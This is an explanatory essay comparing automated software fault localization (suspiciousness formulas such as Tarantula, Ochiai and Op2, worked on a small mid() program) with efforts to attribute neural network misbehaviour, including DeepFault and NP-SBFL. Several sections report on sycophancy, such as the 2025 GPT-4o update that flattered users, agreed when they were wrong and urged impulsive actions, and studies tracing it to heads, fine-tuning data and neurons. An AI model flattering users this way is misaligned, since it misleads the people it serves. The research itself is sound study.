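# What automated software fault localization teaches about attributing neural network misbehaviour

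## What it means to locate a fault in a program or a neural network

Fault localization is the part of debugging that looks for the places in a program responsible for a failure. Since the early 2000s, software engineers have built tools that automate some of this work. Such a tool runs a program on many inputs, records which runs succeeded and which failed, and gives the programmer a list of suspicious lines, ranked from most to least suspicious. More recently, researchers have built tools with a similar purpose for neural networks, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a network misbehaves, these researchers try to attribute the behaviour, which means assigning shares of responsibility for it to parts of the network or to the text it learned from.

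Tools for locating faults in software are older than those for neural networks, and their history includes what happened when people used them. How well that history applies to the neural network tools depends on how similar the two tasks are.

### A fault in a thirteen-line program

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a failure as the event in which a system's service becomes incorrect. A fault is the established or supposed cause of the wrong internal state that leads to the failure. In a program, the failure is the wrong output someone sees, and the fault is the defect in the code.

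Jones, Harrold and Stasko's *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization* (2002) uses an example small enough to check by hand. The program, mid(), reads three numbers x, y and z and should print the middle one. It stores its answer in a variable called m. The fault is in line 7, which runs when y is smaller than z and x lies between them (or equals y). The middle number is then x, but line 7 copies y into m.

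A test is an input paired with the output it ought to produce. The verdict is "pass" if the actual output matches and "fail" if it doesn't. Jones and colleagues gave mid() six tests:

| Input (x, y, z) | Correct output | Actual output | Did line 7 run? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | yes | pass |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | no | pass |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | no | pass |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | no | pass |
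| 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | no | pass |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | yes | fail |

The input 3, 3, 5 runs the faulty line but passes, because x and y are equal and copying the wrong one does no harm. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant when it causes no internal error, and active when it does. Because faults can be dormant, a programmer can't just look for lines that only failing tests run, and mid() has no such line. Line 7 ran in the only failing test and in one of the five passing ones. No other line is as strongly associated with failure, so a tool that scores lines by this association ranks line 7 first. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) describes an older way to find the faulty line, which starts from the wrong output and works backwards through the statements that affected it. In mid(), this leads from the print statement straight to the assignment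 that last set m.

*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) divides debugging into fault localization, fault understanding and fault correction. Here, localization means finding line 7, understanding means seeing that whenever line 7 runs, the middle number is x, and correction means changing y to x. All three are quick in a program of thirteen lines. Many evaluations of localization tools have assumed that in any program, a programmer who looks at the faulty statement recognises the fault at once, which Parnin and Orso call "perfect bug understanding".

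In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed twelve developers on 17 debugging tasks in codebases from their own work. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the failure, 57% building a mental model of what was wrong, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it. The 57% includes both searching for the fault and understanding it, since the developers did both together. In 9 of the 17 tasks, a developer tried a fix and then had to go back to building the mental model. One developer, investigating a deadlock in an operating-system kernel, spent 52 minutes looking for the change that had introduced it and eventually discovered that the latest patch had already fixed it.

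### The parts of a neural network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights, billions of them in a modern model, are numbers set during training and then fixed. Its activations are the values it computes from a particular input, so they change with every input. The weights resemble the code of mid(), and the activations resemble the value of m during one run. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* draws a closer comparison, in which the weights are like a compiled program (the unreadable form a computer executes) and the network's architecture is like the machine that runs it.

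The computation passes through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32. Each token has a running list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of neurons, called MLP blocks, transform the information at a single token. Heads, neurons and whole layers are components, meaning parts that a researcher can examine or change separately.

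So are learned features, though they are harder to identify. A feature is a pattern of activation that goes with some recognisable property of the text, such as the user having just stated an opinion. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, with little loss, provided that few of them are active at once. Researchers still dispute how much real networks do this. One way to handle the mismatch between features and neurons is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry represents a single concept.

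Training sets the weights, usually in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains this model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one marked as better, to shift the weights towards producing the better kind. Some developers add a stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during training.

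### One misbehaviour, three questions

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to the report engineers write after an outage, except that this one was about "an AI personality bug". Asking where such a bug is can mean three different things.

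Locating a fault in a neural network can mean finding which components produce the behaviour while the network runs. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, collected factual questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly once the user had named a wrong answer. They ran each question both ways, then used activation patching, which meant copying activations from the correct run into the wrong one and measuring how far this restored the correct answer. The user's opinion began to affect the output at around layer 12, while the answer formed only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads before layer 17 carried the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement while barely lowering accuracy on the plain questions. In two other models the signal was spread across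 more heads.

These heads do not account for sycophancy in general, though. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues also studied models that reverse an answer when the user disagrees, and found the clearest signal in a sparse set of middle-layer heads.

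A separate question is what in training caused the behaviour, much as the kernel developer wanted to know which change had introduced the deadlock. OpenAI addressed this question when it explained its April update. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company, this weakened the main signal, which had "been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

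Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, reasoning that people reward flattery and models learn to supply it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three model families whose developers had released checkpoints from each training stage. On three sycophancy tests, the fine-tuned checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the same models did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. To trace sycophancy to particular datasets, Yang and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then scored samples of the training data by how strongly they activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets.

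Yang and colleagues call this suggestive, not proof of cause. Training-data attribution in the strict sense estimates how the model would behave if particular examples had been left out or given less weight, and a high score on their measure doesn't establish that. The cause may also lie further upstream, because other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training themselves.

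In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an earlier answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. The second result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, whose base models gave up correct answers under pushback at rates between 59% and 78%. The most likely reason is that the tests differ. Yao and colleagues sent one bare objection and read the answer off the model's probabilities, whereas Yang and colleagues escalated through four rebuttals and had another language model judge the replies.

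Finally, someone who just wants the flattery gone will ask where a change would remove it. OpenAI did not need to know which attention heads were involved to make or plan such changes. It went back to an earlier version of the model, replacing all the weights. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes planned changes to the company's training techniques and to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

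In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained only about 3% of the MLP neurons in two of Google's small Gemma models. They chose the neurons with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses using the model's activations. The chosen neurons are the ones that best predict the behaviour, but this does not show that they cause it. In the smaller model, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language-processing research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics.

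For mid(), the answer to all three questions is line 7. It computes the wrong value, a slip in writing it introduced the fault, and editing it removes the fault. For a network, the three answers may differ. The studies above point to attention heads, fine-tuning datasets and MLP neurons, but they used different models and different tests of flattery, so we can't compare their answers directly to see whether they conflict.

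### How programs and networks differ

People wrote each line of mid() for a purpose, so a reader can ask what line 7 is for and whether it does that. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts ordinary programs, which go from goals to source code to a compiled binary, with networks, which go from a training objective directly to weights and have nothing like source code in between. Nobody assigned a purpose to an attention head, so Chen and colleagues had to infer one from experiments, and it's not certain that heads or neurons are the right units to ask about.

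The record of a run also differs. An ordinary program executes some lines on a given input and skips others, which is why the fourth column of the table above was informative. In most networks, every neuron computes something on every input, so a tool has to use how strongly each neuron activated.

Locating a fault also requires a way to judge whether the behaviour is wrong. For mid(), the specification "print the middle number" settles every possible test. Sycophancy has no comparable specification, and the available tests can give opposite results. In Yang and colleagues' measurements of SmolLM3, a small open model, the full course of training after the base model lowered the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under pushback from 66% to 43%, but raised the rate at which it sided with the user's stated opinions from 71% to 92%. Whether training made SmolLM3 more sycophantic depends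 on which of these counts as the failure. Agreement is also often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in data on which responses people prefer, validating responses often had the biggest advantages where agreeing was appropriate.

The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some expert testers voiced concerns about the model's style before the release, but the company's usual evaluations raised no warning, and none of them tested for excessive friendliness. Without a failing test, a localization tool has nothing to start from. Ordinary software can have this problem too. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

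Software researchers can also check a tool against a developer's fix for a real bug. The fix (the reference patch) shows which lines changed, and a benchmark can count the tool as right if it ranked those lines near the top. The patch for mid() changes one letter. A rollback that replaces every weight in GPT-4o doesn't show which weights were at fault. To have a known answer for a network, researchers usually have to train a behaviour into a model deliberately and then score how well others can find it.

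### What the tools have in common

For all that, the tools have the same outline. Each starts from examples of good and bad behaviour and ends with a ranking.

| Tool | Good examples | Bad examples | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | tests that pass | tests that fail | program statements |
| Chen and colleagues | a question answered correctly | the same question, answered wrongly after the user's opinion | attention heads |
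| Yang and colleagues | answers that disagree with the user | answers that agree with the user | training datasets |
| O'Brien and colleagues | non-sycophantic responses | sycophantic responses | MLP neurons |

In every row, a person or a program still has to act on the list. A programmer reads the code at line 7, or a language model that edits code by itself tries a patch there. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the items at the top of their own ranking. A developer with Yang and colleagues' ranking could rewrite or drop the highest-scoring datasets, but would then have to retrain the model to find out whether that had helped.

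## Scoring program statements from passing and failing tests

Jones and colleagues' tool ranked line 7 of mid() first by counting how many passing and failing tests ran each line. Software engineers call this approach spectrum-based fault localization, and they have since proposed dozens of formulas for turning the counts into a score.

### From test runs to a ranked list

A program spectrum records which program elements each test executed and whether the test passed or failed. The elements can range from single statements to whole packages. In *Augmenting Automated Spectrum Based Fault Localization for Multiple Faults*, Chatterjee, Campos and colleagues lay the spectrum out as a grid of ones and zeros. Each row is a test, each column is a program element, and a 1 means the test executed the element. A separate column, the error vector, has a 1 for every test that failed.

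For each statement, the tool then counts the failing tests that ran it, f, and the passing tests that ran it, p. If the whole suite has F failing tests and P passing tests, then F − f failing tests and P − p passing tests didn't run the statement. A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score, and the tool sorts the statements from highest score to lowest.

Line 7 of mid() has f = 1 and p = 1, in a suite with F = 1 and P = 5. Its score depends only on these four counts, not on what the line computes, how many times a test ran it or what values the variables held.

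*Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) states the intuition behind this approach, which is that a statement is likely to be faulty if many failing tests and few passing tests run it. Formulas differ in how much they lower a statement's score for passing tests that ran it and for failing tests that didn't.

### Five formulas

Pearson, Campos and colleagues, in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compared five of the best-studied formulas:

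| Formula | Suspiciousness score |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | (f/F) / (f/F + p/P) |
| Barinel | 1 − p/(p + f) |
| Ochiai | f / √(F × (f + p)) |
| DStar | f² / (p + (F − f)) |
| Op2 | f − p/(P + 1) |

Jones and colleagues' Tarantula formula compares the share of failing tests that ran a statement with the share of passing tests that ran it. Their tool used the formula to colour lines of source code. Shares work better than raw counts because most suites have far more passing tests than failing ones. Line 7 of mid() gets a score of 1/(1 + 1/5), or 0.83, while a line that every test ran gets 0.50. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) extends this kind of scoring beyond ordinary programs, using it to predict failures in models that control robots.

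Barinel, in the form shown above, is the failure rate among tests that ran the statement. Its scores differ from Tarantula's, but it always ranks statements in the same order because, for a given suite, both scores depend only on the ratio of p to f and fall as that ratio rises.

Ochiai began as a measure of similarity in biology. According to *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization* (2026), software researchers adopted it and found it more accurate than Tarantula on several benchmarks. The square of a statement's Ochiai score is the share of failing tests that ran the statement (f/F) multiplied by the share of tests running the statement that failed (f/(f + p)). The score is high only when both shares are high. If only one of many failing tests ran the statement, its score is low even when no passing test ran it.

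The denominator of DStar counts the tests that are evidence against a statement being faulty, which are the passing tests that ran it and the failing tests that did not. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that DStar is the older Kulczynski coefficient with its numerator raised to a power. The star stands for the exponent, which researchers usually set to 2.

Op2 subtracts a fraction, always below 1, from a whole number. The number of failing tests therefore determines the ranking, and the number of passing tests only orders statements with equal f. Yoo, Xie and colleagues (2014) report in *No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow* that Naish and colleagues designed the formula for a tiny model program, two if-then-else blocks in a row, and proved that it ranks a fault in that program optimally.

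### A worked example

Suppose 4 of a program's 20 tests fail. Statement A contains the program's only fault. All 4 failing tests run it, and so do 4 of the 16 passing tests. Every test runs statement B, which might be the first line of the program. Only one test runs statement C, and that test fails.

| Formula | A (f = 4, p = 4) | B (f = 4, p = 16) | C (f = 1, p = 0) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
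| Tarantula | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| Barinel | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| Ochiai | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A, C, B |
| DStar | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | A, B, C |
| Op2 | 3.76 | 3.06 | 1.00 | A, B, C |

For statement A, the Tarantula score is 1/(1 + 4/16), the Barinel score is 1 − 4/8, the Ochiai score is 4/√(4 × 8), the DStar score is 16/4 and the Op2 score is 4 − 4/17. The five scales are unrelated, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

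Tarantula and Barinel rank C first because no passing test ran it. When p is zero, both formulas give the maximum score, whether one failing test ran the statement or all four did. But three tests failed without running C, so C can't be the only fault. The other formulas take those three tests into account. Ochiai gives C half the maximum score, because a quarter of the failing tests ran C and the square root of a quarter is a half. Since p is zero, DStar's denominator for C is three, the number of tests that failed without running it.

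This protection weakens as more failing tests run C. If two did, C would tie with A under Ochiai at 0.71. If three did, C would rank first under Ochiai (0.87 against 0.71) and DStar (9.00 against 4.00), and only Op2 would still rank A first (3.76 against 3.00).

### Why a fault can rank low

Some ties depend on the formula, like the one between A and C under Ochiai, which another formula would break. Others come from the spectrum. If A is one of five consecutive statements with no branch between them, any test that runs one of them normally runs all five. All five then have f = 4 and p = 4, so every formula gives them the same score. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) calls such a set an ambiguity group. Pearson and colleagues give every tied statement the average of the positions that the tie covers, so A would rank third instead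 of first.

In *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), the size of a fault's tie group was the best predictor of whether spectrum formulas could locate it, with a correlation of 0.56. Using the program's structure to break Ochiai's ties raised the share of faults ranked first by only one percentage point.

A faulty statement also scores lower when a test runs it and passes anyway, which testers call coincidental correctness. The input 3, 3, 5 did this in mid(). *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the same program to show that one such test can break an otherwise perfect match between running the faulty line and failing.

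In the worked example, A has four coincidentally correct tests. One would be enough to rank A below C under Tarantula. A would rank above C under Ochiai until 12 of the 16 passing tests ran A, when the two would tie at 0.50. If all 16 ran it, A would have the same spectrum as B, and every formula would give them the same score.

Sometimes the fault is missing code. In Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs in Java programs, 30% of the fixes only add code, according to Pearson and colleagues. One fix to Google's Closure compiler adds a check for a case that the programmer had overlooked. No statement in the program was wrong before the fix, so a tool could at best rank a neighbouring statement highly. The check would have worked equally well in three places, and Pearson and colleagues give a tool credit for finding any of them. Even when faulty statements exist, there are often several,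 since 76% of the fixes span more than one statement.

A correct statement can also rank above the fault because it runs after something else has gone wrong. Code that prints an error message is typical, since failing tests reach it and passing tests mostly don't. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* describes a fault that sends three failing tests down the wrong path, into a correct statement that no other test reaches. Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar all rank that statement first. A spectrum contains only associations between running a statement and failing. Learning whether the statement affects the outcome requires changing it and rerunning the tests, which is the idea behind mutation-based localization.

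### What researchers have proved for a single fault

Researchers usually compare formulas by trying them on programs with known faults, but the result then depends on which programs and tests they pick. Xie and colleagues (2013) instead define one formula as better than another if it ranks the faulty statement at least as high for every program, fault and test suite. Yoo and colleagues summarise and extend this framework.

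The framework needs several assumptions:

- The program has exactly one fault, and running it is what causes every failure. This rules out missing code.
- The same input always produces the same run.
- Every test has a clear verdict, and the suite has at least one passing and one failing test.
- Whatever rule puts tied statements in order, it keeps them in the same relative order when a different formula produces the tie.

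Under these assumptions, every failing test must have run the fault, so the fault has f = F. Yoo and colleagues plot the possible pairs of f and p as points on a grid and call the edge where f = F the "faulty border". The fault's position on this border depends on how many coincidentally correct tests the suite contains. In the worked example, A and B are on the border and C is not.

All five formulas agree about the order of statements on the border, where a lower p always means a higher score. They disagree only about the statements off the border, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let q be the number of passing tests that ran the fault. Take a correct statement that only some of the failing tests ran, and let r be that share, f/F. The statement ranks above the fault in these cases:

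| Formula | The correct statement outranks the fault if |
|---|---|
| Tarantula, Barinel | p < q × r |
| Ochiai | p < q × r² − f × (1 − r) |
| DStar | p < q × r² − F × (1 − r) |
| Op2 | never |

Since r is below 1 and f is below F, each condition is at least as hard to meet as the one above it. So with a single fault, Op2 does at least as well as DStar, DStar does at least as well as Ochiai, and Ochiai does at least as well as Tarantula and Barinel, which are equivalent. On many programs, several of these formulas will give the fault the same rank.

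Xie and colleagues analysed 30 formulas in this way. They found six groups whose members always rank the fault identically. Two of these groups were maximal, meaning that no formula outside the group was better. Op2 and GP13 belong to the same maximal group. Yoo obtained GP13 by genetic programming, which generates formulas by random variation and selection. GP13 is f × (1 + 1/(2p + f)), which looks quite unlike Op2 but always gives the fault the same rank.

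Yoo and colleagues then extended the analysis from a list of known formulas to every possible one. They proved that a formula is maximal exactly when every point on the border scores higher than every point off it. Any other formula can be made maximal by keeping its scores on the border and lowering all other scores below them. Doing this to Tarantula, Barinel, Ochiai or DStar gives a formula equivalent to Op2, because all five already rank the points on the border in the same order.

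They also proved that no formula is better than all the others. The worked example shows why. A cruder formula, which scores a statement 1 if every failing test ran it and 0 otherwise, is also maximal. It gives A and B the same score, so if ties are broken by source order, B ranks above A because it is the program's first line. Op2 ranks A above B, so it does better when the fault is in A, but the crude formula would do better if the fault were in B and the counts were the same. More generally, whenever two maximal formulas order the border differently, Yoo and colleagues can construct, for each formula, a case in which it beats the other.

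Most programmers would still pick Op2 over the crude formula, with good reason, because the proof covers every conceivable program without accounting for how often each kind occurs. *Human competitiveness of GP* (2017), from Yoo's research group COINSE, makes a similar point: whether a maximal formula is useful depends on how common the faults it ranks well are, and only experiments can show that.

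The theory also covers only the order in which statements are ranked, but some tools use the scores themselves. GenProg, an early program-repair tool, uses them to set how likely it is to alter each statement. Qi and colleagues found that GenProg produced more patches with a formula called Jaccard, f/(F + p), than with Op2, even though Op2 is better in Xie and colleagues' sense. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between scores. In the worked example, Jaccard gives A 0.50 and B 0.20, so a tool that altered statements in proportion to their scores would alter A 2.5 times as often as B. With Op2's scores of 3.76 and 3.06, it would alter A only about 1.2 times as often.

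It isn't clear how much the choice of formula matters on real bugs. Pearson and colleagues varied all the design choices they could identify in such tools and found that the formula was one of the least important. However, *Using a Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut* (2025) reports that ODFL, a tool that looks for faults in compilers, gave notably different results with different formulas.

### Several faults at once

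The proofs depend heavily on assuming a single fault, but large programs almost always contain more than one. Pearson and colleagues note that the extra faults do no harm as long as the failing tests reveal only one. Once the tests reveal two, some tests may fail because of one fault and some because of the other, in which case neither fault has to be on the border.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with five tests and four components, of which c1 and c3 are faulty. Three tests fail. They calculate the Ochiai scores, and the other formulas give the following for the same spectrum:

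| Formula | c1 (faulty; f = 2, p = 0) | c2 (f = 3, p = 2) | c3 (faulty; f = 1, p = 0) | c4 (f = 2, p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Ochiai | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| DStar | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Op2 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

With two faults, the single-fault order is reversed. Op2 and DStar rank c2 first, although it is a correct component that every test runs. Ochiai finds c1 but ranks c3 last. Tarantula, which tied for last in the single-fault order, ranks both faults joint first. In the earlier example, it ranked C too high because it gave no weight to the three failing tests that did not run C. Here, it is correct to give no weight to the two failing tests that did not run c3, because c1 caused those failures.

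The three-fault program in *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* shows the same reversal. A programmer going down the Tarantula list would read an average of 1.5 correct statements before reaching the last fault, compared with 6.5 for Ochiai and 8 for DStar. Both programs are small illustrations, so they show that the order can reverse but not how often it does.

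One way round the problem is to fix the top-ranked fault, rerun the tests and recompute the scores. In Chatterjee and colleagues' example, fixing c1 makes two of the three failing tests pass. Only the test that runs c3 still fails, and c3 moves from last place to first. But this takes a round of repair and testing for every fault, and developers don't normally fix bugs in the order a tool lists them.

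*Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* introduces FLITSR, a method that imitates the procedure without fixing anything. FLITSR takes the top-ranked element, sets aside every failing test that ran it, and scores the remaining elements again, repeating this until no failing tests remain. It then drops any of the collected elements that aren't needed to account for all the failures, and moves the others towards the top of the list. Across several sets of programs with multiple faults, a programmer using FLITSR would read 30% to 90% fewer correct elements than with the best ordinary formula.

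FLITSR depends on a good first choice. Chatterjee and colleagues' tool, Artemis, reduces this dependence by trying several of the top-ranked components, treating each in turn as if it were faulty and had been fixed. It also allows for the possibility that some tests may still fail after the imagined fix because of another fault. Artemis improved the EXAM score, the share of the program a user would read before reaching a fault, by about 17% on average.

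### Recording more than coverage

Yoo and colleagues concluded from their proof that researchers could design formulas for particular projects or kinds of fault, and could also look for evidence outside the spectrum. Smytzek and colleagues looked for such evidence by recording 17 kinds of information about program runs, for 310 faults in 20 Python projects. Besides the lines that ran, they recorded the branches taken, where the program set and later used each variable, and how the values of variables compared with one another.

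For mid(), the comparisons solve the problem of coincidental correctness. The inputs 2, 1, 3 and 3, 3, 5 both run the faulty line 7, but y is smaller than x only in 2, 1, 3, the input that fails. It is the only one of the six tests that meets both conditions. These conditions also explain the bug, because copying y gives the wrong answer exactly when line 7 runs with y smaller than x.

Over all 310 faults, comparisons between pairs of variables had the strongest correlation with failure. But knowing that a program fails when y is smaller than x doesn't tell a programmer which line to read, so these comparisons don't replace coverage. Besides the lines executed, the most useful information for locating the fault was which functions had run and where variables were set and used. Combining several kinds of information worked better than using executed lines alone.

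## Applying the same scores to neurons

A suspiciousness formula needs only four counts, so it can rank anything that is active in some runs and inactive in others. In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) used Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar to rank the neurons of image classifiers. To their knowledge, nobody had applied fault localization to neural networks before.

### DeepFault

DeepFault starts with a trained network and a set of labelled test images. A correctly classified image counts as a passing test and a misclassified image as a failing one. A neuron counts as executed on an image if its activation exceeds a preset threshold. So f is the number of misclassified images that activate the neuron, and p is the number of correctly classified images that do. The tool scores only neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input pixels and the final answer. It analyses each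 class of image separately because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.

Eniser and colleagues treat the k neurons with the highest scores as suspects. They look for a group because many neurons contribute to a network's output, and they see little value in finding a single defective one.

A programmer can often tell whether a suspicious line of code is wrong by reading it, but can't judge a neuron by reading its weights. Eniser and colleagues therefore tested suspicious neurons by altering images to increase the neurons' activations. For each correctly classified image, DeepFault calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect each suspicious neuron's activation. It averages these effects over the neurons and shifts every pixel in the direction that raises their activations, by at most 10% of the pixel's range. If the network misclassifies the altered image,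 Eniser and colleagues take this as evidence that the suspicious neurons' weights are poorly trained.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on six small networks. Three read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with at least 95% accuracy, and three classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 with 70% to 76% accuracy. As a baseline, they also altered images to excite randomly chosen neurons.

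On the digits, exciting ten neurons that Ochiai flagged as suspicious cut accuracy to between 13% and 23%, while exciting ten random neurons left it between 75% and 87%. The results on photographs varied more. On the smallest network, exciting ten flagged neurons cut accuracy to 16%, compared with 79% for random neurons. On the largest, it cut accuracy only to 88%, compared with 91% for random neurons. DStar did no better than random choice on the photographs.

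Tarantula did best on the photographs and DStar worst, which reverses the order researchers have proved for programs with a single fault. That proof relies on every failing test executing the faulty code, but no single neuron is guaranteed to be active in every misclassification.

Eniser and colleagues attribute DStar's poor results to the location of its suspects. In the largest photograph network, most were in early layers, which influence the answer less than later layers do. This suggests that the test partly measures influence, since exciting an influential neuron could cause errors even if its weights were fine. The altered images also don't isolate individual suspects. When DeepFault altered digits to excite only the top Tarantula suspect, it also raised the activations of most of the ten highest-ranked neurons.

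Nobody had planted a fault in these networks, so there was no correct answer to check the rankings against. Eniser and colleagues did not repair any of the neurons they found and left that to future work.

### Scoring paths of neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault scores each neuron separately, although an error in one neuron spreads to others. Their method, NP-SBFL, looks for suspicious paths through the network:

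1. It takes the network's score for the class it chose and divides this score among the neurons of the previous layer, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The technique is called layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. In each layer, it keeps the smallest set of neurons that together account for more than 70% of the score.
3. It ranks these neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel and links the top k in each layer into a path.
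4. It alters correctly classified images to excite the path one layer at a time, while keeping the suspects in earlier layers active.

Hashemifar and colleagues used the same two datasets as DeepFault and networks of the same sizes. They report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for NP-SBFL with Tarantula and 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. These figures seem to be the percentage of misclassified altered images that activated the suspects, so a high rate doesn't mean that the network misclassified most of the altered images. With Ochiai, DeepFault's rate on the largest CIFAR-10 network is 100%, but that network classified over 99% of DeepFault's altered images correctly.

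The accuracy on altered images is more informative. On the same network, with Tarantula and k set to 50, it was 31% for NP-SBFL and 86% for DeepFault. Some of this gap may be because NP-SBFL intervenes more strongly. It selects k suspect neurons in every layer, whereas DeepFault selects k in the whole network. Its altered photographs also looked less natural by a standard measure of image quality, and on the digits it changed the images 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as DeepFault did.

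NP-SBFL's evaluation has the same main limitation as DeepFault's. It measures how easily a network can be made to fail by exciting the suspect neurons, and none of its seven research questions concerns repair.

### What is lost in the transfer

DeepFault's threshold turns each activation into a yes or no, and moving the threshold can reorder the list.

Suppose a network sees 100 images of the digit 4 and misclassifies 10. Neuron A has an activation above 0 on all 100 images, and above 0.5 on the 10 misclassified images and 10 of the others. Neuron B has an activation between 0 and 0.5 on 8 misclassified images and 24 correctly classified ones, and is at 0 on the rest. Their Ochiai scores are:

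| Threshold | Neuron A | Neuron B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.45 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.00 | A |

Hashemifar and colleagues call DeepFault's threshold arbitrary. They count a neuron as active whenever its output is above 0, a natural choice for their networks because the neurons output exactly 0 when their combined input is negative. But this rule treats a barely active neuron the same as a strongly active one.

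Research on language models suggests a better cut-off. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that routes each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A spectrum could therefore count a neuron as executed only when its activation is near these extremes. DeepFault's rule, which counts only high activations, would miss the negative extreme.

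But the right cut-off probably differs between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

Even with a good threshold, the score measures only association. A neuron that responds to smudged handwriting would be active on many misread digits, although the smudges cause the errors and the neuron might even help the network cope with smudges. In programs, code that prints error messages ranks too high for a similar reason.

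There may also be no particular fault to find. Hashemifar and colleagues point out that a misclassification doesn't necessarily imply a bug, since nobody expects a network to classify everything correctly. A network with 70% accuracy misclassifies about 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Some of these errors may come from having too few neurons or too little training data, rather than from any particular neuron.

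### Whether a neuron is a meaningful unit

A ranked list of neurons is most useful if each neuron has an identifiable function. Many researchers came to doubt that each one does, partly because a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Errors on cats and errors on cars would both raise such a neuron's score, and retraining it to fix one could damage the other. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

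This is why many researchers turned from neurons to learned features. Few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active at a time, so it is easier to say which ones were "executed". But the autoencoder approximates the original network, so a feature's score could reflect the autoencoder's mistakes.

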